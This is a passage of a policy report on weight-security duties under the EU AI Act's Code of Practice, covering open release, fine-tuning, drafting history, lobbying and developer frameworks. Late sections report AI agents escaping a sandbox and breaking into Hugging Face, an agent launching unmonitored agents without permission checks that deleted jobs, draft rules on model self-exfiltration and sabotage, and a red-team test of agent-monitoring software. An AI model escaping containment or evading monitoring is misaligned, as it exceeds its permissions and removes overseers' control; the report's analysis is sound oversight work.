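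Neither developer had made those weights public before the leak, so the Code's duty to protect them would still have applied if the models had been classed as systemic-risk, but they were much too small to qualify. The largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, around one-eighteenth of the Act's threshold.

Commitment 6 does not specify who has to make the weights public for the duty to protect them to end, so the duty seems to end even if a thief posts them online, at least for that version of the model. This is reasonable, since guarding the remaining copies would protect nobody, but it does not excuse the poor security that led to the leak. The leak could also end the duty for all of other providers' weaker models.

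### Duties that continue after release

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to protect them, but almost all the other duties in the chapter still apply. The AI Act has lighter documentation rules for open-source models, but according to the European Commission, providers of systemic-risk models must meet all their obligations whether or not the model is open.

The signatory must continue to monitor the model, although it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. Samwald and colleagues suggest watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. With some exceptions, the signatory must also update the Model Report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable. It must report serious incidents and tell users, and companies that modify the model, how to report them. It must keep its incident records for at least five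 years and its technical documentation for at least ten.

Monitoring lasts until the "retirement" of the model from the market. The Code does not explain what this means for an open model, which other websites may offer long after the provider has removed its own copy.

When Commitment 6 stops applying, so do the measures against sabotage in Appendix 4, which also leaves a small gap. An attacker who replaced the official download with a tampered file could reach every new user. The provider can publish a digital fingerprint so that users can check the file, and the general duty in Article 55 may still require this or something similar.

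### When does a company that modifies a model become its provider?

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

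If the original is a systemic-risk model and a company neither knows nor can estimate its training compute, the company uses a third of the Act's threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 39 days on 1,000 H100 chips at peak speed. In the example, this substitute is a sixth of the cutoff based on the actual figure, so a company planning a large modification benefits if the original provider publishes that figure.

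A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and take on all the duties in Article 55, including security. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

The criterion measures how much compute a modification uses rather than how dangerous the modified model is. Removing a model's refusals takes little compute, and a modest amount of training on the right data might make it much better at hacking. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification is significant. But its FAQ presents the one-third threshold as the test, and a company could reasonably rely on that.

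#### An open model, fine-tuned in private

Suppose a security firm downloads an open systemic-risk model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, uses another 10^23 FLOP to train it on records of the firm's past break-ins, and keeps the new model private. That is 1/200 of the compute that would make the firm a provider, so the firm has no duties under Article 55. The original provider's duty to protect the weights ended when it released them, and it has no control over the firm's servers. So nobody has a duty under the Act to protect the new weights, even if the new model is better at hacking than any model the public can download.

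If the firm had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have exceeded the compute threshold. It could still argue that a model it uses only in-house is not on the EU market. The capability exemption would not apply under the risk-based reading, because the firm's model is better at hacking than the free models.

#### A closed model, fine-tuned on its provider's servers

Suppose a bank pays a provider to adapt a closed model to the bank's documents. The bank uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and stores the new weights on its own machines. The European Commission decides case by case who has modified a model. It says control over the weights may be an important factor, and gives this kind of fine-tuning as an example. On that basis, the provider has modified its own model. The result is another version of the same model, which the provider must protect under Commitment 6.

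A provider with 20,000 such customers may have 20,000 more entries in its register. Many will be for small files that contain only the changes to the main weights and are of little use without them. The bank holds no weights, but it should protect its account because an intruder with its password could use the model.

#### Closed weights on someone else's servers

A company that develops a model may let a cloud company offer it to customers, or install a copy on a ministry's own servers. The Commission counts both as placing the model on the market, and the developer is still the provider. Because the public cannot download the weights, the provider must protect both copies, using contracts where it cannot protect them itself. It can also run the model in a trusted execution environment, which might have prevented a leak like Mistral's.

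The ministry may then fine-tune its copy. It controls those weights, so it probably counts as the modifier, but a small training run does not make it a provider. The fine-tuned weights still contain nearly everything in the original, so a thief who took them would effectively have the closed model. The provider should assume that its duty extends to this copy and write the contract accordingly.

A developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly barring others from distributing or using its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider and takes on the Article 55 duties, which include protecting the weights if they are closed.

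### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open models emphasise ownership and cost. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also calculates that the best open model comes close to the leading closed model at 60% of the price. The two rules in Commitment 6 suit supporters of open models fairly well, since the Code does not ban open release or require anyone to protect weights that are already public.

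Their objections concern parts of the chapter other than the capability exemption. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a response to the third draft, argues that open developers face "an impossible challenge" in assessing risks such as loss of control and harmful manipulation, for which it says there is no established scientific method. It also doubts that the duties would affect only 5 to 15 companies, because small teams increasingly build leading models from open components. These criticisms are relevant after an open release, when a small developer has to monitor a model that it cannot observe.

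Critics of open release worry most that anyone can remove a model's safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot make users keep such safeguards.

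A critic could also object that the capability exemption applies no matter how the best openly available model became available. One careless release by a company outside the Code reduces what every signatory with a weaker model has to do. A defender could reply that the harm has already happened by then, and that signatories should spend their security budgets on newer models. This reply is convincing only if the open model is better in every dangerous respect. The closed model may have one dangerous strength that the open model lacks, and a provider that compares only average scores would miss it.

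## How did the security commitment change between drafts?

Neither the second draft of December 2024 nor the third of 11 March 2025 contains the capability exemption, so the drafters must have added it between the third draft and the final text of 10 July 2025. In those four months they also removed the requirement to reach SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop a well-equipped criminal gang, and the duty to aim higher when a provider could foresee attacks by states.

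The final text is still stricter than the drafts in some ways. It makes its list of security objectives compulsory, whereas the third draft gave its list only as examples.

### The drafting process

The AI Office chose 13 experts to chair four working groups. The office looked for expertise, experience and independence, including an absence of financial interests, and a balance of gender and geography, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, which covered security. Around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of the member states, took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

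Drafting went quickly. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, just under four weeks on the second (over Christmas) and 19 days on the third. The AI Office received 354 responses to its survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. The final text still came ten weeks after the AI Act's target date of 2 May 2025.

The survey form for the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), limited each answer on systemic-risk measures, such as risk analysis, to 500 characters (roughly 80 words), compared with 2,000 for transparency and copyright. This left little room for technical argument, though participants could upload longer documents. The Office promised to keep the responses confidential, so outsiders can see what a participant asked for only if someone published it.

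| Text | Date | Required level of security | What signatories had to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Apparently none | Weights and "assets" |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | The RAND SL3 benchmark | Unreleased weights and associated assets, such as algorithmic insights |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | At least the RAND SL3 security goal "or equivalent" | Unreleased weights and associated assets, including training data and code |
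| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No named level, but a minimum Security Goal | The model and its physical infrastructure |

### The second draft: SL3 and 100% targets

The first draft covered safety and security in one joint measure. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* describes the draft's security content as access control and measures to protect weights and assets. The experts presented the draft as a foundation for later versions and included open questions (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025).

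Some respondents wanted more concrete mitigations. In response, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave security its own commitment and specified a security level that the experts believed "to be appropriate for Signatories". This suggests that the first draft had not specified a level. The experts said they expected feedback on their choice.

Commitment 12 of the second draft would have required signatories to protect their weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". Each benchmark in RAND's report is a list of measures, so on a strict reading signatories would have needed all 40 measures that RAND adds at SL3, as well as those for the two lower levels. These include checks on suppliers, which Appendix 4 of the final Code lacks.

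The draft also had its own list of 26 practices that signatories' measures "will include". It encouraged but did not require signatories to work towards SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal their weights.

The experts proposed two indicators, which they described as preliminary, each with a target of 100%. One was the share of copies and versions of the weights that had the required protection, and the other was the same share for interfaces and access points. A provider with 540 checkpoints that left one unprotected on a test server would have scored 99.8% and missed the target. But it could only have reported that figure if it knew about the forgotten copy, so a provider with poor records could have reported 100%. The experts also printed the target for copies a second time, under a measure on public disclosure, where it makes no sense.

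### The third draft: outcomes, and a duty to plan for states

Respondents to the second draft complained that the security measures were too prescriptive. The experts responded with an "outcome-based approach". They replaced the SL3 benchmark with the SL3 "security goal", which concerns the attackers a system can stop, and made the listed practices "illustrative examples". A signatory could have skipped any of these practices if it reached SL3 another way.

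The draft was inconsistent about this freedom. The main commitment allowed SL3 "or equivalent", but the detailed Measures, II.7.1 to II.7.5, called for at least SL3 without mentioning an equivalent. Under those Measures, a provider could have chosen its own safeguards, but they would have had to "accord with" technical standards such as NIST SP 800-53.

Several of the other changes made the commitment stricter:

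- Training data and training code joined algorithmic insights as examples of associated assets.
- AI models became possible insiders, and the draft mentioned both self-exfiltration and sabotage by a model. The experts wrote that they wanted to account for "rogue internal deployment".
- Under Measure II.7.8, signatories would have had to implement security in line with at least SL4 "or equivalent" if they could "reasonably foresee" attackers at RAND's level OC4, which covers the standard operations of leading state cyber institutions.

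The last of these required what the second draft had only encouraged. The main commitment also mentioned SL5 as an example of a higher goal, but none of the measures specified when a signatory would need to meet it.

The experts dropped the numerical targets from the whole Code and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They also let signatories prioritize the models that posed the greatest risk, for example by protecting later checkpoints before earlier ones.

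### The final text

The final text replaced the reference to SL3 with a Security Goal that each signatory writes for itself, subject to a minimum. It also moved the description of the outside attacker to the Glossary and made it much more precise. The drafts had called this attacker "well-resourced" without specifying the resources, and relied on RAND's report for the numbers.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
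|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Well-resourced non-state actors | Well-resourced non-state-level adversaries | About ten professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million |
| Insiders | Insider threats, with no mention of AI | People and AI systems | People and AI models, as well as accidental leaks |
| State attackers | SL4 or above encouraged if the signatory expects them | SL4 or equivalent required if it reasonably foresees them | No separate rule; "other expected threat actors" |
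| Listed practices | 26, all compulsory | 25, all illustrative | 25 compulsory objectives, each with a default measure |
| Freedom to substitute | None in the commitment | Any measures that reach SL3 and accord with the standards | Any measure that achieves the same objective |
| Standards | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and others | Largely the same | None compulsory; signatories describe how far they align with standards or other guidance |
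| Coverage targets | 100% of copies and of interfaces | None | None |
| Protection ends | On secure deletion or open release | On secure deletion or a decision to release | On secure deletion or when anyone can download the weights |
| Exemption for weaker models | None | None | Models inferior to a downloadable one |

Changing when protection ends closes a gap in the third draft. Under that draft, a provider could have stopped protecting its weights as soon as it decided to publish them, even if the upload was a month away. A thief could then have taken the weights before the provider had finished its safety work.

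The exemption for weaker models is harder to trace. The third draft let signatories compare a new model with an older, safe one, but only to reduce the work of assessing the new model's risks. Its security commitment applied to every systemic-risk model, no matter how far the model lagged behind the best open models. Stakeholders had no chance to comment on the exemption's wording in a published draft, which may help explain why it leaves so much open, such as which capabilities to compare.

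Some individual practices became weaker with each version. Under the second draft, signatories would have had "frequent security reviews" by an accredited third party. The third draft offered "regular" reviews by an independent outsider as an example, and only "as necessary to mitigate systemic risks". The final text requires external validation only if a signatory's own expertise is inadequate. Both drafts also listed storing the weights on dedicated devices, one of the SL3 measures that the final text omits.

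The second draft included a limit on the number of people with direct, unhardened access to weights. The third draft left this limit out of its examples, but the final text restored it. The experts also added two practices that neither draft had listed: integrity tests for staff and checks for tampering with training data.

The third draft would have given the public more detail about security. It required any published copy of a Model Report to describe security measures "with the greatest level of detail possible given the state of science", provided this did not undermine them. The final text calls only for high-level summaries, and not in every case.

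### Who asked for these changes?

In their notes on the second and third drafts, the experts attribute three changes in the security commitment to feedback. They named SL3 because respondents wanted more concrete mitigations, shifted the focus to outcomes because respondents found the measures too prescriptive, and allowed some models to be prioritized over others after comments about proportionality. The notes don't identify the respondents.

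The final text has no such notes, so readers can only infer why the experts removed SL3, dropped the duty to reach SL4 or added the capability exemption.

#### Microsoft's two papers

Two position papers in the German parliament's public lobbying register show what Microsoft, a large provider, wanted. The register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists them under Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent them to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. Both dates fall after the AI Office's deadlines for comments on the relevant drafts. Microsoft may have given the experts similar comments directly, but the register records only its contacts with German politicians and officials.

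The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, calls the security expectations "overly prescriptive", including those for protecting stored weights. Microsoft wanted "more risk-based and outcome-oriented security measures" that reflected differences in risk between the protected assets. It also wanted the Code to leave the details to technical standards where feasible.

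A month later, the third draft did much of this. It focused on outcomes, let signatories set priorities by risk and kept the standards. The similarity does not show that Microsoft caused the change, because other companies probably made the same complaint and the experts already favoured an outcome-based approach. In their December note on safety mitigations, they had called it "likely most effective".

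The April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, does not mention SL3, so it provides no evidence that Microsoft asked for SL3 to be removed. Its only comment on Commitment II.7 is that it overlaps with three other commitments, on risk assessment and safety mitigations, and that the experts should merge them. The experts did not follow this suggestion for security, which remained a separate commitment.

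Microsoft proposed that the Code should encourage external assessment of a model where, among other conditions, the provider "lacks sufficient internal expertise". The final text has almost the same condition for external security reviews. But Microsoft was writing about model tests, for which the final text kept external evaluation as the default. The similar wording does not establish that the security condition came from Microsoft, since the experts may have borrowed the idea or thought of it themselves.

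#### Other companies and civil society

Google lobbied on the Code too. Its entry in the same register, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers. One, 102 pages long, went to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the day the consultation on the second draft closed. The entry gives the length and recipient of each paper but does not summarise Google's position on security.

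Industry associations focused on the administrative burden. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve of them called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step in an open letter and complained about its reporting obligations. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final text as simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the Act. The security commitment fits that description, since the third draft called for "state-of-the-art security mitigations", while signatories to Commitment 6 promise an "adequate" level of protection, the word used in Article 55.

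Civil-society groups had broader concerns. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, responded to the third draft by comparing general-purpose models to car engines. She argued that regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that contains it. Her argument supports strong duties on model providers, but it does not help to choose between SL3 and another standard. Hugging Face's objections to the same draft, on behalf of open developers, also concerned risk assessment more than security.

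#### Why might the experts have removed SL3?

The experts may have avoided naming SL3 partly because RAND itself warns against using its levels as a standard. Naming SL3 would also have tied a European compliance document to a text that a private American organisation could revise or withdraw. The experts instead wrote RAND's description of the attacker into the Glossary, which kept the substance of SL3 without relying on RAND's text.

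Providers may also have objected to SL3 in the confidential survey or in their workshops with the chairs, since it is expensive and some of its measures slow down research. Both explanations may be true. The first better explains the decision to keep RAND's description of the attacker almost word for word, because a provider that wanted less security would have gained little from removing only the SL3 label. Neither explains why the duty to prepare for attacks by states was also removed.

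### Is the final text weaker?

The final text's minimum for protecting against a ten-person gang is about the same as the third draft's, because the third draft's SL3 security goal and the final text's minimum Security Goal cover the same attacker. The final text's detailed requirements are much less demanding than those of the second draft, which pointed to RAND's full list of measures.

The final text is also easier to enforce than the third draft when a provider has no register of its model copies. Under the third draft, the provider could have argued that it reached SL3 without one. Now it must at least show that it can account for every copy in some other way.

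Most of the losses fall outside this minimum. The commitment no longer includes associated assets, and the capability exemption removes some models entirely. Without compulsory standards, the Code also offers less on subjects that Appendix 4 omits, such as supply-chain risk. NIST SP 800-53 has a family of controls on that risk, and under the third draft the AI Office could have asked a provider how its measures aligned with them.

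The biggest loss between the drafts is in protection against state attackers. Larkfield, the invented provider, expects to face routine operations by state intelligence services once its model reaches Tier 2. Under the third draft, it would have needed SL4 or its equivalent at that point, and the AI Office could have checked its measures against RAND's detailed list for SL4. Under the final text, Larkfield must meet the goal it has written, but it can propose a much shorter list of measures and argue that they are enough.

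The drafting history also bears on whether a provider that expects a state attack has to plan for one. A provider that didn't want to could point out that the experts included an explicit duty in March and deleted it by July. The AI Office could reply that both earlier drafts linked stronger security to the attackers a signatory expected or could foresee, and that "other expected threat actors" expresses the same link more briefly.

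The Office has the better argument, though the deletion counts against it. Measure II.7.8 made foreseeable state attacks relevant and fixed the level of security that would follow. The final wording clearly drops only the fixed level. If a provider expects a state to attack, that state is still an expected threat actor under the final wording, so the provider would have to include it in its Security Goal. The provider would, however, have more freedom to decide which state operations its defences should stop, and how.

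## What have developers said they have in place?

Developers have published many promises to protect their weights and a few lists of the controls they use, but very few results of attempts to break those controls. The AI Office can see more in the confidential Model Reports, so a company that publishes little does not necessarily have weak security.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, seven of which signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. All twelve are large or well funded, and they do not include Mistral AI, a European signatory. Two of the seven signatories compared have since published new documents, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

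| Company | Document | Attackers its security is meant to stop | RAND level named | What triggers stronger security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026; Risk Report, August 2026 | Most non-state attackers, and unsophisticated insiders | SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons |
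| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | None named | None | None stated, though its separate Preparedness Framework has one |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Those that match the RAND levels | SL2, SL3 or SL4 | Dangerous ability in areas such as weapons, hacking or AI research |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | None | "High" or "critical" risk rating |
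| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | None named | None | Critical ability in weapons, hacking or automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | None | None stated |
| Meta (did not sign) | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | None named | None | "High" or "critical" risk rating |

The Google, xAI and Meta documents cited here are the versions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Companies often revise such documents, so these versions may be out of date.

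Google is the only company in the table that links RAND levels to its own models. It recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could seriously help people build weapons or hack computers, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that automates it. SL2 is weaker than the Code's minimum Security Goal, which is close to SL3. Google reasons that the people a weapons or hacking model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is probably true, but a more skilled thief could steal the weights and post them online. As a signatory, Google must meet the Code's minimum whatever its own framework recommends.

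For models with a "critical" risk rating, Meta promises to prevent theft only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic calls its stronger set of protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. It first used them in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for weapons-related abilities. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below that threshold not to need them.

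In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights. A second employee must approve access to the weights. Staff log in with hardware security keys, their computers run only approved software, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems. Some of these controls, such as the second approval and the hardware keys, are stricter than the defaults in Appendix 4 of the Code.

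The next Risk Report, in August, again lists ten controls. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them without saying which. In February it had marked only one such omission, about approval by a second employee. Readers now can't fully rely on any of the ten, though there are good reasons to hide weak points from thieves.

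Anthropic is unusually clear that ASL-3 is not meant to stop some attackers, including state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state actors with state-level resources. The outside attacker that the Code requires every signatory to plan for is a ten-person gang with neither state backing nor that much money, so ASL-3 seems to cover it.

Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That definition depends on access rather than skill, and it includes the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic's Security Goal under the Code has to cover insider threats, so it would fall short if it were the same as ASL-3.

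A developer's safety policy may differ from the documents it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. One is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's SB 53 and which it says also covers how it protects weights.

### OpenAI's account of how it meets the Code

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It also serves as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI must have under the Code, and it has a two-page section on security.

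OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logging for the weights. It also says it limits the rate of access through interfaces, regularly reviews who has access, screens and trains staff, and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. The list closely follows the headings of Appendix 4. OpenAI's security programme also covers training data, for which Appendix 4 has no measures against theft.

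OpenAI does not say whom these controls should stop. It sorts models into three tiers of hacking ability but does not link any tier to a level of security. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a company policy on severe risks, does link capability to security. A model with "High" capability needs a matching set of security controls, and OpenAI must halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified controls for that level. An outsider could not tell from either document whether OpenAI plans for a group of ten attackers or a hundred. The full version that goes to the AI Office may be more specific, since a Security Goal must specify the attackers.

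OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It describes how the company has aligned its practices with the Code through testing before release, outside experts and its two frameworks. On security, it refers readers to the Frontier Governance Framework and adds nothing about weights. It does not mention that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face earlier that month.

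### How much has anyone tested?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published three kinds of evidence about their security: promises, descriptions of current practice and test results. But neither appears to have published the results of a simulated attack on the systems that store its weights.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | Names the attackers in and out of scope | Promises "appropriate" security and names no attackers |
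| Reported practice | Ten controls, some with secret caveats; a list of recent improvements without figures | A short list of controls without figures |
| Tests and incidents | Outline of an outside test of its monitoring; accounts of several incidents | Certificates and audits, without the reports; detailed account of the July escape |

OpenAI has an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II audits, but neither measures security against a particular attacker. The July escape was a harder test of one control, sandboxing. OpenAI had written in May that it ran models in sandboxes with restricted connections. It apparently did, but the agents still escaped.

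A staff member of METR, an outside organisation, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and rud.is reports that Anthropic has fixed some of them. The software could help catch an agent that tries to copy the weights, so the test is relevant to insider threats but not to outside hackers.

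Besides listing controls, the August report describes two incidents. In one, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. They could use the key for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and they did not reach the weights, but Commitment 6 is also meant to prevent this kind of unauthorised access.

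In the other incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions, so a less disruptive agent might have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

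These are substantial changes, but without figures, outsiders cannot tell how many such accounts remain. In October 2024, Anthropic already had a non-binding plan to remove lasting, high-privilege access to the weights and grant only temporary access (Anthropic, 2026). The plan also included decoy files that look like model weights and checks on outside software, two kinds of SL3 measure that Appendix 4 leaves out. Neither is among the ten controls in the 2026 reports, though Anthropic presents those controls only as notable examples.

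### Commitments that became narrower or later

Anthropic has published more about its commitments than its competitors, which makes its retreats easier to find. Three of them concern security.

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic reduced the range of insiders that the standard had to stop. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic's reasons, given in the policy's changelog, were that:

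- the weapons risk behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to come from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from theft; and
- few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk.

The second reason is weak, because a single employee could post the weights online for anyone to use, and a leak, unlike a jailbreak, can't be patched. Anthropic may still be right that such a leak is unlikely. Two months later, in its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic said the update had "clarified" which attackers were in scope, though "narrowed" would have been more accurate.

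Anthropic retreated a second time in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

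This argument applies better to pauses than to security. Strict security does slow research, but a company whose weights are stolen also loses its lead to a competitor. Other companies have also left room to change their commitments based on what competitors do. Google has written that whether it adopts its own recommendations may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, and OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

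In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the reference to SL4 and the recommendation that companies guard against insiders up to the chief executive. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi is more critical of how AI companies treat their thresholds, and predicts that a company whose model crosses one in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a way around it. The blogger argues that a commitment is useful only if the company keeps it in such cases too.

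In the third case, Anthropic delayed part of a study of isolated networks. It had planned to finish the first phase, with an inventory of the necessary components and a first estimate of costs, by 15 May 2026. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

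In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity would be lost, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But Anthropic's *Previous goals* had described the project as including physical security to match, and the company said it had not focused on that. Fixing ordinary weaknesses first was sensible, since criminals are more likely to exploit those.

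The timetable for the general improvements is harder to defend. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for such models. The models could therefore arrive months before most of the improvements are in place, and Anthropic does not claim that the improvements would amount to SL4.

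### What independent assessors found

Outside assessments mostly compare documents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies to each measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the industry had already discussed most of the practices in the draft, but a written policy does not show that a company follows it.

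The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the final Code's security measures with company frameworks. It credits Anthropic with clearly defining which attackers are in and out of scope, and with requiring documented compliance when its models run on other companies' machines. The comparison is part of an index that graded eight developers. The best overall grade was a C+, but grades also cover matters such as governance and current harms, so they are a poor guide to who protects weights best.

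*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores cover risk management as a whole, but one of the most common gaps also matters for security. Companies rarely put a number on the risk they will accept, and without one they cannot say how unlikely a theft must be for their security to be good enough.

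The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It reviews the evidence on AI risks and does not score individual companies' security.

Assessors with access to confidential material have concentrated on subjects other than weight security. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which used some non-public information, did not cover it. The review examines one part of Anthropic's February report and concludes that the report does not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, may request an outside review of any Risk Report. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report when the report came out.

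### What US states require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify how strong the protection must be or which attackers it must withstand. Developers must follow their own frameworks and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They may leave out details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

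A company is therefore easier to penalise under SB 53 if it publishes a precise promise than if it publishes a vague one. OpenAI uses the same document for California and as its public summary for the EU, so its caution in California also limits what Europeans can read.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law on weights, requiring developers to describe their practices in detail but letting them choose how strong those practices are. The version the legislature first passed went further, calling for protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Illinois also enacted a frontier AI law in July 2026, so the largest developers will soon have to follow three states' rules.

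The EU approach sets a minimum level of security but keeps most of the evidence confidential, which is roughly the reverse of California's approach. When a company publishes a framework for California, the Office can compare it with the Model Report and ask about any differences. It could start by asking why Anthropic's published standard leaves out the insiders who have access to the weights.

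## Would these measures stop a state?

These measures would probably not stop a state with a leading intelligence service that is determined to get the weights. The default measures in Appendix 4 suit a threat like the Code's ten-person gang, and even a routine operation by such a service can involve about twenty times as much work as the gang's. A provider that expects a state attack probably has to plan for one under Measure 6.1, but the Code does not set out what that would take.

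The measures would still stop some state operations, because spies sometimes use simple methods. In late 2023, a group that Microsoft attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft's own systems by guessing the password of an old test account. The group read senior executives' emails and later reached some source code. The account had no multi-factor authentication, a basic precaution that Appendix 4 calls for.

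### Which states have the means and a motive?

RAND collected public clues about the scale of state hacking. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. These figures are rough, and some come from the countries' rivals. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 routine operations a year. Such a country could attack all 21 full signatories of the Code once a year and have most of its capacity left.

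States have different motives for stealing model weights. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, but US export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. Stolen weights would spare them a training run, though they would still need chips to use the model. Russia has no developer near the frontier, so it would gain more capability from a theft than China would. North Korea's hackers steal mainly for money and could sell a model. The United States already has the strongest models, but it has the means to spy on European providers, and they can't assume that an ally never would.

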